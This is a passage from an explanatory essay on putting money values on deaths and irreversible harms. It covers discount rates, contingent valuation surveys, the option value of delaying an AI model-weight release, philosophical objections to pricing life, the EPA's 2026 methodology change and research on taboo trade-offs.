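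Counting future people also changes how much worse it is to kill everyone than almost everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a disaster that kills almost everyone and a disaster that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* recounts the argument that the step from peace to the first disaster is larger if only the present generation counts, but the step from the first disaster to the second is larger if all generations count equally. If only people alive now count, killing 99% of them costs $115 quadrillion at $14.2 million each, almost as much as killing everyone. But if the survivors' descendants would soon rebuild the population, and later lives also count at a discount rate of 1%, killing the last 1% would add about $156 quadrillion.

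Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* calls it cold and impersonal to measure the tragedy of extinction by the lost wellbeing of people who would never exist. It looks for a reason to fear extinction that is closer to people's own values and practices.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object on more practical grounds to basing policy on future lives. Governments would have to reduce the risk of extinction even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government could not do. For instance, if avoiding extinction is valued at $1.7 quintillion, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk would justify spending $1.7 trillion, compared with $116 billion if only people alive today are counted. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes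 than governments spend now.

Jones's results partly support them, since the best amount to spend is at least 1% of national income in most of the simulations, even without counting future people. But when Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a middle-aged American, the best share of income to spend in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

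## Can an irreversible harm be given a price?

Human extinction is the most extreme irreversible harm, but companies and governments can also cause smaller ones, such as wiping out another species or publishing a file that criminals will always be able to copy. To put such a harm on a loss exceedance curve, an analyst needs a single figure for costs that may never stop.

### What "irreversible" means

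Strictly speaking, every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. People who call a harm irreversible usually mean something narrower. It may be impossible to undo, like a death. It may be too expensive or slow to undo, like the loss of a large forest that people could in principle replant. Or the lost thing may have no substitute. An artificial river, for example, would not satisfy someone who valued the wild river it replaced for its origins and history.

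A harm can be irreversible without being serious. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent, but nobody takes special precautions to prevent it. Something irreplaceable can also have a finite value, since people will pay something to save a species but not everything they have.

Courts can sometimes avoid pricing a harm by ordering a project stopped. In 1987 the US Supreme Court wrote that money can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, and that when such injury is likely, the balance of harms will usually favour such an order. An analyst drawing a loss exceedance curve in money has to either price the harm or leave it out.

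### A yearly loss that never ends

The standard method is to estimate what the harm costs each year and convert all the future years into one sum today, which economists call capitalising. If the harm costs h a year, starting next year, and the discount rate is r, the loss is

L = h ÷ (1 + r) + h ÷ (1 + r)² + h ÷ (1 + r)³ + … = h ÷ r.

L is also the sum that, invested at the rate r, would pay out h every year forever. A permanent harm of $10 billion a year therefore counts as a loss of $500 billion at 2% and $143 billion at 7%. The next table compares it with harms that cost the same each year but eventually end.

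| Duration of a $10 billion yearly harm | Loss at 2% | Loss at 3% | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $9.8 billion | $9.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 10 years | $90 billion | $85 billion | $70 billion |
| 50 years | $314 billion | $257 billion | $138 billion |
| For ever | $500 billion | $333 billion | $143 billion |

At a 2% discount rate, a permanent harm costs $186 billion more than one that ends after 50 years, but at 7% the difference is only $5 billion. An analyst who uses 7% has therefore almost assumed that permanence doesn't matter.

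The US government has used all three rates in recent years. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) contrasts the 3% and 7% in the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) 2003 guidance on judging regulations with the 2% in its 2023 version. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) derives the 2% from the average return on ten-year government bonds over 30 years, which was 1.7% after inflation, plus 0.3% to allow for a different measure of inflation. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) withdrew the newer guidance on federal programmes that April and reinstated the 1992 version.

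Under the rules for regulations, the price of the $10 billion harm fell from $500 billion to between $143 billion and $333 billion, although nobody had learned anything new about the harm. The lower rate also has a weakness, because it is based on ten-year bonds, whose yields reflect the return investors want for waiting ten years, while 82% of the $500 billion comes from harm more than ten years away.

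The result also depends on whether the yearly harm h will grow or might stop. The loss is h ÷ (r − g) if the harm grows by a share g each year, and h ÷ (r + q) if it has a constant chance q of ending each year. At a discount rate r of 2%, growth of 1% a year raises the loss from $500 billion to $1 trillion, while a 2% yearly chance of ending lowers it to $250 billion. The highest of these losses is four times the lowest, and no one can measure g or q for the distant future.

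### The cost of putting things back

If someone can repair the damage, the discount rate matters much less. Suppose that spending $50 billion now would end the $10 billion yearly harm after five years. The loss is then the repair bill plus five years of harm, which comes to $97 billion at 2% and $91 billion at 7%. The repair bill gives the analyst a firm starting point, but it does not measure what people lost, because a repair can be cheap even after years of serious harm, or cost more than the thing was worth to anyone.

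In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration, and paid $1 billion to settle state and federal claims. Official guidelines require governments to spend such settlements on restoring what was damaged or acquiring something similar.

Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, call restoration a "vacuous concept" when a spill kills large numbers of animals and disrupts ecosystems for years. A government can compensate by protecting other land and wildlife, but to decide how much protection is enough, it has to know how highly the public valued what was lost. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never be able to tell whether a remedy is enough.

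### Asking people what they would pay

Most Americans never visit Prince William Sound, so their spending cannot show what it is worth to them. To find out, the state of Alaska paid for a survey using contingent valuation, a method economists also use to price small risks of death.

Interviewers visited a random sample of American homes and questioned 1,043 people for about 40 minutes each. They spent almost half that time describing the spill and a plan to prevent another, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound for ten years. They then asked each person whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. The share who said they would vote for it fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120.

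From these answers and a follow-up question at a different price, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying that by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. As with Righetti's death tolls, an analyst adding up losses needs the mean rather than the median. A cautious estimate of the mean gives a total of $4.87 billion, and an estimate from a fitted curve gives $7.19 billion.

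People also did not always value the harm the interviewers described. About half expected a future spill to do either more or less damage than the Exxon Valdez spill, and a third thought the escort ships would not fully work. Some objected that Exxon should pay for everything. A statistical correction for all three raises the median from $30 to $48.

The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman reject the whole method in *Contingent Valuation*. They object to the "embedding effect", in which people give similar answers for things that should have different values. Surveys about risks of death have the same problem. Diamond and Hausman propose an adding-up test, which checks whether the value of two goods together equals the value of the first plus the value of the second to someone who already has the first. To their knowledge, no survey had passed one. Hausman (2012), in a later article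 also called *Contingent Valuation*, concludes that people invent their answers on the spot and that policymakers should give the surveys no weight. As an alternative, he points to trustees who work out what restoration would cost, though that brings back the problems of the repair bill.

Carson and colleagues reply that people in the Alaska survey who expected more damage said they would pay more, and people who doubted the ships would work said they would pay less. This is weaker evidence than an adding-up test, because people who care most about wildlife may also expect the worst. A repeat of the survey two years later gave almost the same result, so the answers are stable, but people might still not pay what they said. A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow accepted such surveys as useful information if they follow strict rules. Haab, Interis and colleagues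 (2013) dispute Hausman's reading of the evidence in *From Hopeless to Curious?* and regard the debate as still open.

Researchers have kept using the method. A later survey, designed to answer criticisms of the earlier ones, put the damage to natural resources from the 2010 BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico at $17.2 billion (Kiderra, 2017, *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*).

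Even if the Alaska survey was accurate, it did not price an irreversible harm. Interviewers told respondents that natural processes would remove almost all the remaining oil from the beaches within a few years, that bird populations would recover in three to five years, and that no Alaskan bird species faced extinction. The survey included the last point because it had mattered to early discussion groups. People would therefore probably pay more to prevent a permanent loss, but the survey can't show how much.

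### The value of waiting to learn

Some irreversible harms result from decisions that could be postponed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. It shows that waiting has an extra value, which economists call the quasi-option value, if the benefits are uncertain, logging is irreversible and the authorities will know more later. Claude Henry independently published the same idea that year.

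Suppose the invented AI developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy published weights, so the developer could never recall them. Public weights bring a benefit of $10 million in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that they also cause $150 million of harm in the second. By the start of the second period, the developer will know whether the weights are dangerous. The example ignores discounting.

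| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $20 million | −$130 million | $5 million |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish without learning | $10 million | −$140 million | −$5 million |
| Wait, learn, publish only if safe | $10 million | 0 | $9 million |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares publishing now, worth $5 million, with never publishing, worth zero, so the developer would publish. But waiting and learning is worth $9 million, because the developer avoids the harm entirely, although it gives up the first period's benefit. If it waited without learning anything, its best choice in the second period would be not to publish, which is worth zero. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, or $9 million.

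In symbols, let P be the result of publishing in the second period, which is either $10 million or −$140 million. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(P, 0)] − max(E[P], 0) = 9 − 0 = $9 million,

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result when the developer learns P before choosing, and the second is the result when it has to choose on the average alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the difference can never be negative, because information can be ignored. It also does not depend on disliking risk.

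Economists define the term in two ways. The definition used here, from Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), measures what learning adds once the developer has decided to wait. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* instead measures how much better waiting is than the best choice the developer could commit to now, which is $9 million from waiting minus $5 million from publishing now, or $4 million. Under either definition, the developer should wait because that difference is positive.

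With these payoffs, waiting is better than publishing now if the chance of harm is above about 7.1%. Publishing now has a positive average value until that chance reaches 13.3%, so an analyst who ignored the option to wait would recommend publishing too early if the chance were between 7.1% and 13.3%.

Waiting is worth less, or nothing, if the developer won't learn from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the authorities decide about development. But outsiders might discover a model's dangers only by using it. If they could use it only after publication, the developer would learn nothing by waiting. But if the developer could first offer access that it could withdraw, it could learn without committing itself.

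Waiting is useful only if the developer also acts on what it learns. Sunstein describes a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about people's reluctance to tear down projects they have already built. If the developer would release the weights half the time even after learning that they were dangerous, waiting would be worth only $2 million. The developer would then do better to commit in advance to withholding dangerous weights.

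Waiting can also cause permanent losses. If the weights helped doctors save lives, publishing them later would not bring back the people who died during the delay. In money terms, if publishing brought $15 million in the first period instead of $10 million, publishing now would be worth $10 million, more than waiting.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica that found the quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary factors, such as how quickly forests become more valuable as they grow scarcer. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the option to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

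None of this value belongs in the loss from an event. If the published weights cause the harm, the loss is $150 million, whether or not the developer could have waited. Adding $9 million would mix the damage with the merits of an earlier choice. The OECD likewise treats quasi-option value as a gain from deciding better, not as part of what a forest is worth. An analyst can instead draw one curve for each choice. If the developer publishes now, the curve shows a 10% chance of losing $150 million. If it waits and learns, that step disappears, and the analyst can compare this reduction in risk with the benefit the developer gives up.

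### Lost control and entrenched power

These methods work much less well for a lasting loss of human control over AI, or for a small group that uses AI to entrench itself in power. To capitalise such a harm, an analyst first needs its yearly cost. If the harm were as bad as losing 10% of world output, about $11.6 trillion a year, the total loss would be $580 trillion at a 2% discount rate and $166 trillion at 7%. If it were as bad as losing 1%, both totals would be a tenth as large. There is no evidence for choosing between 1% and 10%, and measuring the harm by output could even count it as a benefit, for example if a regime abolished elections but made the economy grow faster.

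Putting a price on irreversible harm can give strange results. The Swiss government values a lasting and perhaps irreversible loss of trust in the state at 87 billion francs at most. At a discount rate of 2%, that equals a permanent loss of 1.74 billion francs a year, or about 190 francs per resident. Many people would surely pay more than that a year to keep a government they could trust.

The cost of repair can't put a price on this harm either, because whoever held power would have every reason to prevent the repair. A survey would have to describe the outcome as precisely as the Alaska interviewers described the dead birds, and nobody knows enough about the outcome to do that.

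The calculation for waiting is more useful here because it can be solved for the size of harm above which waiting is better. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that published weights lead to a lasting loss of control, and that waiting would reveal the danger. With the same benefits as before, waiting is better if the harm is worse than about $10 trillion, roughly a month of world output. Many people who couldn't name a price for human control would be confident that it is worth more than that. The developer can then decide without a price, although it still has no figure to plot on a loss exceedance curve.

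A curve that counts only one year's costs also doesn't show how long a harm lasts. Suppose two events each have a 0.1% yearly chance and each cost $10 billion in the first year. The first event does no damage after that year, but the second brings in a permanent regime that costs $10 billion every year. Both events appear at the same point on the curve. Yet 50 years from now, the chance of suffering the first harm in that year will still be 0.1%, while the chance of living under the regime will have risen to 4.9%.

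Capitalising the loss at a discount rate of 2% separates the two events by moving the second to $500 billion. The analyst should then record that sum only in the year the regime begins, since adding another $10 billion in each later year would count the harm twice. But the developer's epidemic also causes $500 billion of economic damage, so the two disasters would now look alike on a curve of economic damage. The epidemic does its damage once, and an economy can recover from it, while the regime would cost only $10 billion in its first year but would outlast everyone who remembered life before it.

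## Can life and money be measured in the same unit at all?

Pricing a death or capitalising a permanent harm assumes that some sum of money can measure the loss. People who deny this may mean that lives and money are incommensurable, which means that no unit measures both. They may mean that the two are incomparable, which means that nobody can even rank a loss of life against a loss of money. Or they may accept the ranking but object that it is wrong to exchange one for the other.

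Two things can be compared even if they are incommensurable, meaning that no single unit measures both. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives the example of justice and mercy. A state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden letting one driver off a parking ticket. The philosopher Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" for what Chang calls "incomparable", so the two can seem to disagree when they are only using the word differently.

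A loss exceedance curve requires a ranking of years, which an analyst can sometimes produce without a common unit. The invented AI developer's epidemic kills more people and does more economic damage than its cyberattack, which is worse than the outage on both counts, so the three scenarios rank in the same order at any price per death. The order of the hurricane years 1900 and 2005 depends on that price, because 1900 had more deaths and 2005 had more damage.

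Even a complete ranking would not be enough to draw the curve in money, because it would not show how far apart to place the epidemic and the cyberattack on the axis, or what the average yearly loss is. Chang concludes that if values are incommensurable, cost-benefit analysis is at best a crude rule of thumb.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagines someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but that seems wrong too. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. In general form, it runs:

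1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good either.

The argument also applies to the developer's choice between eliminating the outage and eliminating the cyberattack. Suppose its managers think neither choice is better. On a money scale, that means they value a death at $16.7 million, the price at which the better choice switches. Then they learn that the outage does $21 million of damage in an average year instead of $20 million, and they still think neither choice is better. Now they would have to value a death at $18.3 million. If both judgements are sound, no single price per death can represent them.

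Philosophers disagree about what this means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several views. One is that one option is better, but the managers don't know which. John Broome defends another, that "better" is vague like "bald", so some cases have no definite answer. Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

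To support this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. A small step along the series should not make comparison impossible, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

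On any of these views, the managers have a range of acceptable prices instead of one. More evidence could narrow the range if they are merely ignorant, but not if the options are on a par. The range still has limits, because hardly anyone thinks that saving 60 people is on a par with saving $60, or with saving $60 trillion, which is about half the world's yearly output. An analyst could draw one curve for a price near each end of the range, so the small-improvement argument is a better objection to an exact price than to a money axis.

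Accepting a range can also lead to wasteful choices. Suppose a government considers a vaccination programme that saves ten people to be on a par with a flood wall that prevents $100 million of damage, and also with one that prevents $95 million. It could give up the better wall for the vaccines, and later give up the vaccines for the worse wall. Each choice would be permissible, but the government would end up $5 million worse off. Chang answers that people choosing between options on a par can commit to one, which gives them a reason to stick with it. An official price per death could serve as such a commitment, even if it was chosen rather than discovered.

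### Refusing to compare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts another of Raz's arguments, in which someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month and is indignant. Raz thinks this is because refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of being a companion. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be irrational. In his view, people who would name a price may live well in other ways, but they are not capable of that relationship.

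Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument is also hard to extend to safety budgets. The spouse in Raz's example is offered money to give something up, whereas a railway does not have that kind of relationship with its passengers and prices their lives to decide how much to spend on protecting them.

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, thinks that calling something good means roughly that it is rational to value it, and that a comparison with no practical function is neither true nor false. For example, if you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owed to your mother and your friend, not which was worth more overall.

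Chang replies that people sometimes do need to make the comparisons that Anderson considers pointless. A railway dividing its safety budget between preventing deaths and preventing damage to freight, for example, has a practical reason to compare them, so the comparison seems to pass Anderson's own test. It is harder for a dollar figure for a permanent loss of human control over AI to pass that test if the figure would only fill a gap on a chart without informing any decision.

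Someone can think it is wrong to trade lives for money and still accept all of these comparisons. Elvik (2018), in *The Value of Life*, points out that although selling your vote is illegal, the right to vote is not infinitely valuable, because a society can spend only so much on upholding it. Similarly, suppose the developer could earn $1 billion by knowingly letting 60 people die. At $14.2 million each, the deaths come to $852 million. That is less than the developer would earn, but the difference would not excuse letting them die. A moral rule against such a trade limits how the developer may use its curve, but the curve can still show deaths on a money scale.

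### Nobody can compensate the dead

Broome's best-known objection concerns the "compensation test", which economists have often used to justify cost-benefit analysis. A project passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Under this test, the value of a loss is the least money the loser would accept for it. *Trying to value a life* (Broome 1978) applies the test to someone the project will kill. Leaving bequests aside, money is no use to the dead, so no finite sum would compensate that person.

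By that reasoning, any project that kills one person has an infinite cost, even if it spares millions of people great suffering. Broome agrees that rejecting every such project would be absurd. The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid the problem by asking people how much money they would accept to take on a small risk of death, before anyone knows who will die.

Broome tests Mishan's solution with a series of cases. In one, a computer has listed the people a project will kill, and the list is in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone will accept a modest payment for a small risk of death. If the government opened it, the people named would refuse any sum. The government can therefore get the project approved by keeping the box shut.

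In another case, one project will kill a known person and a second will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify. If the second project spreads the risk over 100 million people, each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Each would accept $142 to bear that risk, or $14.2 billion in total, while the first project's known victim would accept no sum. Anyone who followed Mishan's method would therefore choose the project that kills a thousand.

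Broome thinks money is a poor way to measure death because no amount of it could compensate someone for dying, but he does not conclude that life is infinitely valuable. Similarly, if no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, roses would be a poor way to measure the value of a fine day, but it would not follow that the day is infinitely valuable. A planner can use the compensation test to approve a project in which nobody loses, but not to show that a project is wrong just because somebody does.

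Defenders of the value of a statistical life (VSL), such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Kip Viscusi, reply that it puts a price on small risks, not on people. This addresses the objection that economists are offering to buy people's lives, but not the case of the sealed box, in which particular people will die whether or not anyone knows their names.

In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) rejects the distinction altogether. He argues that a risk of death is bad only because death is bad, so a 1 in 10,000 risk is one ten-thousandth as bad as dying. The compensation people demand rises faster than the risk, as in Howard's black pill example, because a higher risk makes them less likely to live to spend the money.

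This matters more for an exceedance curve than for a decision about a safeguard, because the curve's horizontal axis shows the loss in a year when the cyberattack has already killed 60 people. The $852 million shown there is not a sum that could make up for their deaths.

In the lecture, Broome proposes measuring the value of a life by what people would pay for a little more of it, then adjusting for how much money matters to each person. This suggests a better reading of the figure, as the size of the loss of ordinary goods that would be as bad as a death, rather than as compensation. The adjustment would change many of the official values, because a dollar matters more to a poor person. In the simplest version of the proposal, a year of healthy life has the same value in every country, whereas the OECD's values make a death in Luxembourg count 80 times as much as one in Tanzania.

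### Does a price cheapen what it measures?

In the 1981 article *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Kelman worries that pricing a thing invites people to reconsider whether it is worth so much, whereas saying it is not for sale helps to protect its value. Kelman compares pricing to using a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures.

Kelman also objects to using people's private choices to set public values. Someone may show racial prejudice in private but still support laws against discrimination. People may likewise take risks in their own lives but want their government to be more careful. Wages for dangerous jobs are especially doubtful evidence, because the workers who take those jobs may have few alternatives or be unusually willing to take risks.

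The magazine printed several replies to the article in its next issue. DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, points out that people who value a family relationship still phone less often when calls cost more. In another reply, the economist Robert Solow suggests reading "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice". When a health service chooses between hospital beds and preventive treatment, it gives up some lives to save others, and dollars are only a convenient unit for measuring that trade-off.

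Solow's reply is a good answer to the complaint that money is the wrong unit, but it doesn't address the worry that announcing a price changes how people think. That worry is a claim about psychology, and Kelman supported it with everyday examples, such as praise being worthless if someone has paid for it. Experiments on how people react to companies that price lives test the claim more directly.

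Kelman wants officials to deliberate about rights and duties instead of doing the calculation. Three economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, reply that officials could then do favours for special interests and avoid spelling out the trade-off by calling that degrading. By contrast, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling's book *Priceless* (2004) argues that cost-benefit analysis is itself less open than it looks, because few people can follow the technical arguments.

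The US transport department's price per death illustrates both points. The department left out two studies with very high results, which few citizens would notice, but it published that choice, so anyone who looks can recalculate the figure. Outsiders can check much less when officials deliberate without calculating a figure.

### Does every safety budget contain a price?

The most common reply to all these objections is that nobody can avoid pricing life. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* gives the usual reason, which is that money for safety has many other uses, so deciding how much to spend puts a dollar value on safety, at least implicitly. If a regulator spends $1 billion to save 100 people, it has "in effect" valued each life at $10 million or more.

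Kelman answers that the regulator may never have thought of that number. In a cost-benefit analysis, someone chooses a price first and uses it to calculate the decision, but in ordinary deliberation people decide without a price and an onlooker works one out later.

Kelman is right about this. Suppose the same regulator rejects a rule that would save another 100 people for $500 million. By the same logic, it values a life at less than $5 million. No single price fits both decisions, so the regulator cannot have been applying one. A price can be calculated from a decision even if the regulator did not use a price to make it.

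But the calculation is still useful. The regulator could have saved the same number of people for half the money, and it should be able to say why it didn't. Perhaps the people protected by the expensive rule had never agreed to the risk, while those protected by the cheaper one had. If the regulator has no such reason, at least one of the decisions was probably a mistake. It can find that mistake without believing that a life is worth $5 million or $10 million.

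Real spending is far less consistent than this. In a 1995 study, Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared 587 ways of saving lives. Elvik reports that the cost per year of life saved ranged from less than zero, for measures that save money overall, to more than $10 billion. Tengs and John Graham later estimated that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year by spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures.

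Heinzerling objected that many of the expensive environmental rules in the data had never taken effect, so they were not taking money away from cheaper measures. Money is also hard to move from one measure to another. If a regulator drops a rule that costs factories $100 million, the factories won't necessarily spend that money on vaccines. The 60,000 deaths are therefore better understood as the number a single planner with one budget could prevent than as the number caused by refusing to price life.

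A planner with a fixed budget does not always need to put a price on a death. If one measure prevents a death for $1 million and another for $10 million, moving $100 million from the second to the first prevents 90 more deaths, whatever a death is worth. The planner does need a price to decide how large the budget should be, and some exchange rate when the measures prevent different kinds of harm.

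That exchange rate need not be in dollars, but using another unit does not make it less arbitrary. Elvik describes American states that rank road safety measures by converting each accident into an equivalent number of accidents that only damage property. A fatal accident counts as 10 of these in Massachusetts and 292.8 in Ohio, but people in Ohio are unlikely to value staying alive 29 times as much.

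### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone. In its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, the agency said that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision (EPA, 2026). It had often multiplied tons of pollution by one national average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. It also considered the health effects less certain now that the air is cleaner. It will keep reporting emissions in tons, and may price the health effects again once it trusts its models.

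A point-by-point response from the research institute Resources for the Future, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, objects that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly supported its methods. Fine particles also harm people at levels below the legal limit, which is a policy decision and doesn't mark where air becomes safe. The EPA still put a dollar value on costs, even though they are uncertain too.

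At a 3% discount rate, the EPA estimates that its gas turbine rule will save $34 million to $87 million overall, mainly because it allows more efficient turbines that burn less fuel. These turbines also emit more nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles. The EPA's yearly figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to a 765-ton fall in emissions if operators build few of the turbines and a 220-ton rise if they build twice as many. The savings are largest when pollution is highest, so somebody has to decide whether the extra money is worth the extra pollution, but the analysis gives no way to compare them. It also counts fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life, while its emissions table stops in 2032.

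Critics say that an unpriced benefit counts as zero. That is true in the EPA's total for net costs, but not in the document as a whole, which describes the deaths and diseases that the pollution causes. The law is unclear on how much weight such a description should get. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of the EPA's air office, told NPR that the agency has to consider both benefits and costs but that courts have not ruled on how, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

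In public debate, people can easily quote a total without mentioning what it leaves out. In *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, McDonald (2026) describes how officials claimed huge savings from ending greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, using a figure that included none of the limits' benefits.

The change in method did not necessarily cause the weaker rule. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the EPA's 2024 proposal included an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits. The final rule has no such estimate, but it also cuts emissions by much less, and the EPA could have chosen a weaker rule first and then dropped an inconvenient number.

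The EPA's reasons also differ from Kelman's, since it did not argue that pricing lives is immoral or impossible. Most of its doubts concern earlier steps in the calculation, from tons of pollution to the air people breathe, and from there to the number who die. Those doubts apply equally to estimating the number of deaths, which the EPA did not do either. Kelman wanted officials to weigh lives saved against dollars spent, but the EPA gave them tons of pollution to weigh against the dollars instead.

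An earlier EPA decision shows that an estimate of deaths might have been enough. When the agency tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. It put the net benefits at up to $46 billion, with as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply costs of about $600 million, or roughly $130,000 for each death prevented. Every official American price for a death is many times higher, so officials could have approved the limit without agreeing on one.

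## How do people and juries react to organisations that price lives?

Kelman worried that putting a price on something changes how people value it. Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people think less of anyone who weighs a life against money, even someone who then saves the life. American car makers have faced this reaction in court, where lawyers have shown juries the companies' own calculations of what a death was worth.

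### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

If someone asked what your children are worth in dollars, you would probably find the question offensive as well as hard to answer. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock explain this reaction with Fiske's theory that people use four sets of rules in their relationships. In a family, people give what they can and take what they need. In an army, rank decides. Among voters, everyone gets an equal share. In a market, people exchange things at a price. A trade-off is taboo when someone applies market rules to something that belongs under one of the other three, such as by paying for a vote or an adopted child.

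A tragic trade-off sets one sacred thing against another, such as one life against another. "Sacred" here means that a community treats the thing as too important to compare with ordinary goods, whether or not the reason is religious. People find tragic trade-offs painful but accept that somebody has to make them.

Whether people consider a purchase taboo depends partly on their politics. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked student political activists about ordinary purchases, such as food and medical care, and nine taboo ones, such as votes and human organs. Their index of outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians hardly objected to either, while socialists disliked even some of the ordinary purchases.

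### The hospital administrator

In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a hospital. In four versions, Robert can pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the $1 million on things like better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the other four, two boys need the only available liver. In both sets, Robert either finds the choice easy and decides quickly, or finds it very difficult and thinks for a long time. Participants rated his decision from 1 to 7 on scales such as how bad, foolish, unfair and disgusting it was. The table shows the average outrage.

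| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants thought worse of Robert when he deliberated for a long time between Johnny and the money, even if he saved the child, but better of him when he deliberated for a long time between two children. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that people distrust anyone who spends that long on the dollar value of a child's life. In their story, the longer decision was also the harder one, so participants may have minded that Robert found the choice hard rather than how long he took. A company that draws a loss exceedance curve could face both complaints, because its analysts may work on the question for months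 and the curve is evidence of that work.

People who read about money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, scoring 4.88 on the seven-point scale compared with 4.06 for those who read about two boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people who have merely thought about a taboo trade-off try to reaffirm the value it threatened. They concede that the story may simply have convinced readers that hospitals need more organs.

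The experiment involves a particular child, Johnny, so it does not directly test how people react to the value of a statistical life (VSL). But jurors in a case about a death are also considering a particular person.

### How firm is the taboo?

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for things people say they would not trade for any amount of something else. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who think no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. When they asked people to think of counterexamples, some became less absolute, which suggests that part of the resistance comes from not having considered a hard enough case.

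Scientific American reports that people who are offered cash to give up a sacred value become angry and less flexible in negotiations. In one of the studies in *Who is Willing to Sacrifice Sacred Values for Money and Social Status?*, women felt more outrage than men at decisions that compromised ethical values for money or status, and saw less business sense in them.

Describing the same choice differently may reduce outrage more than offering money does. The hospital's $1 million could have bought equipment that saved other patients, and if the story had said so, Robert would have been choosing between lives. The table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, since when Robert thought for a long time and then let Johnny go without a liver, outrage was 5.71 if he did it to save money and 3.33 if he did it to save another boy.

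### The Ford Pinto

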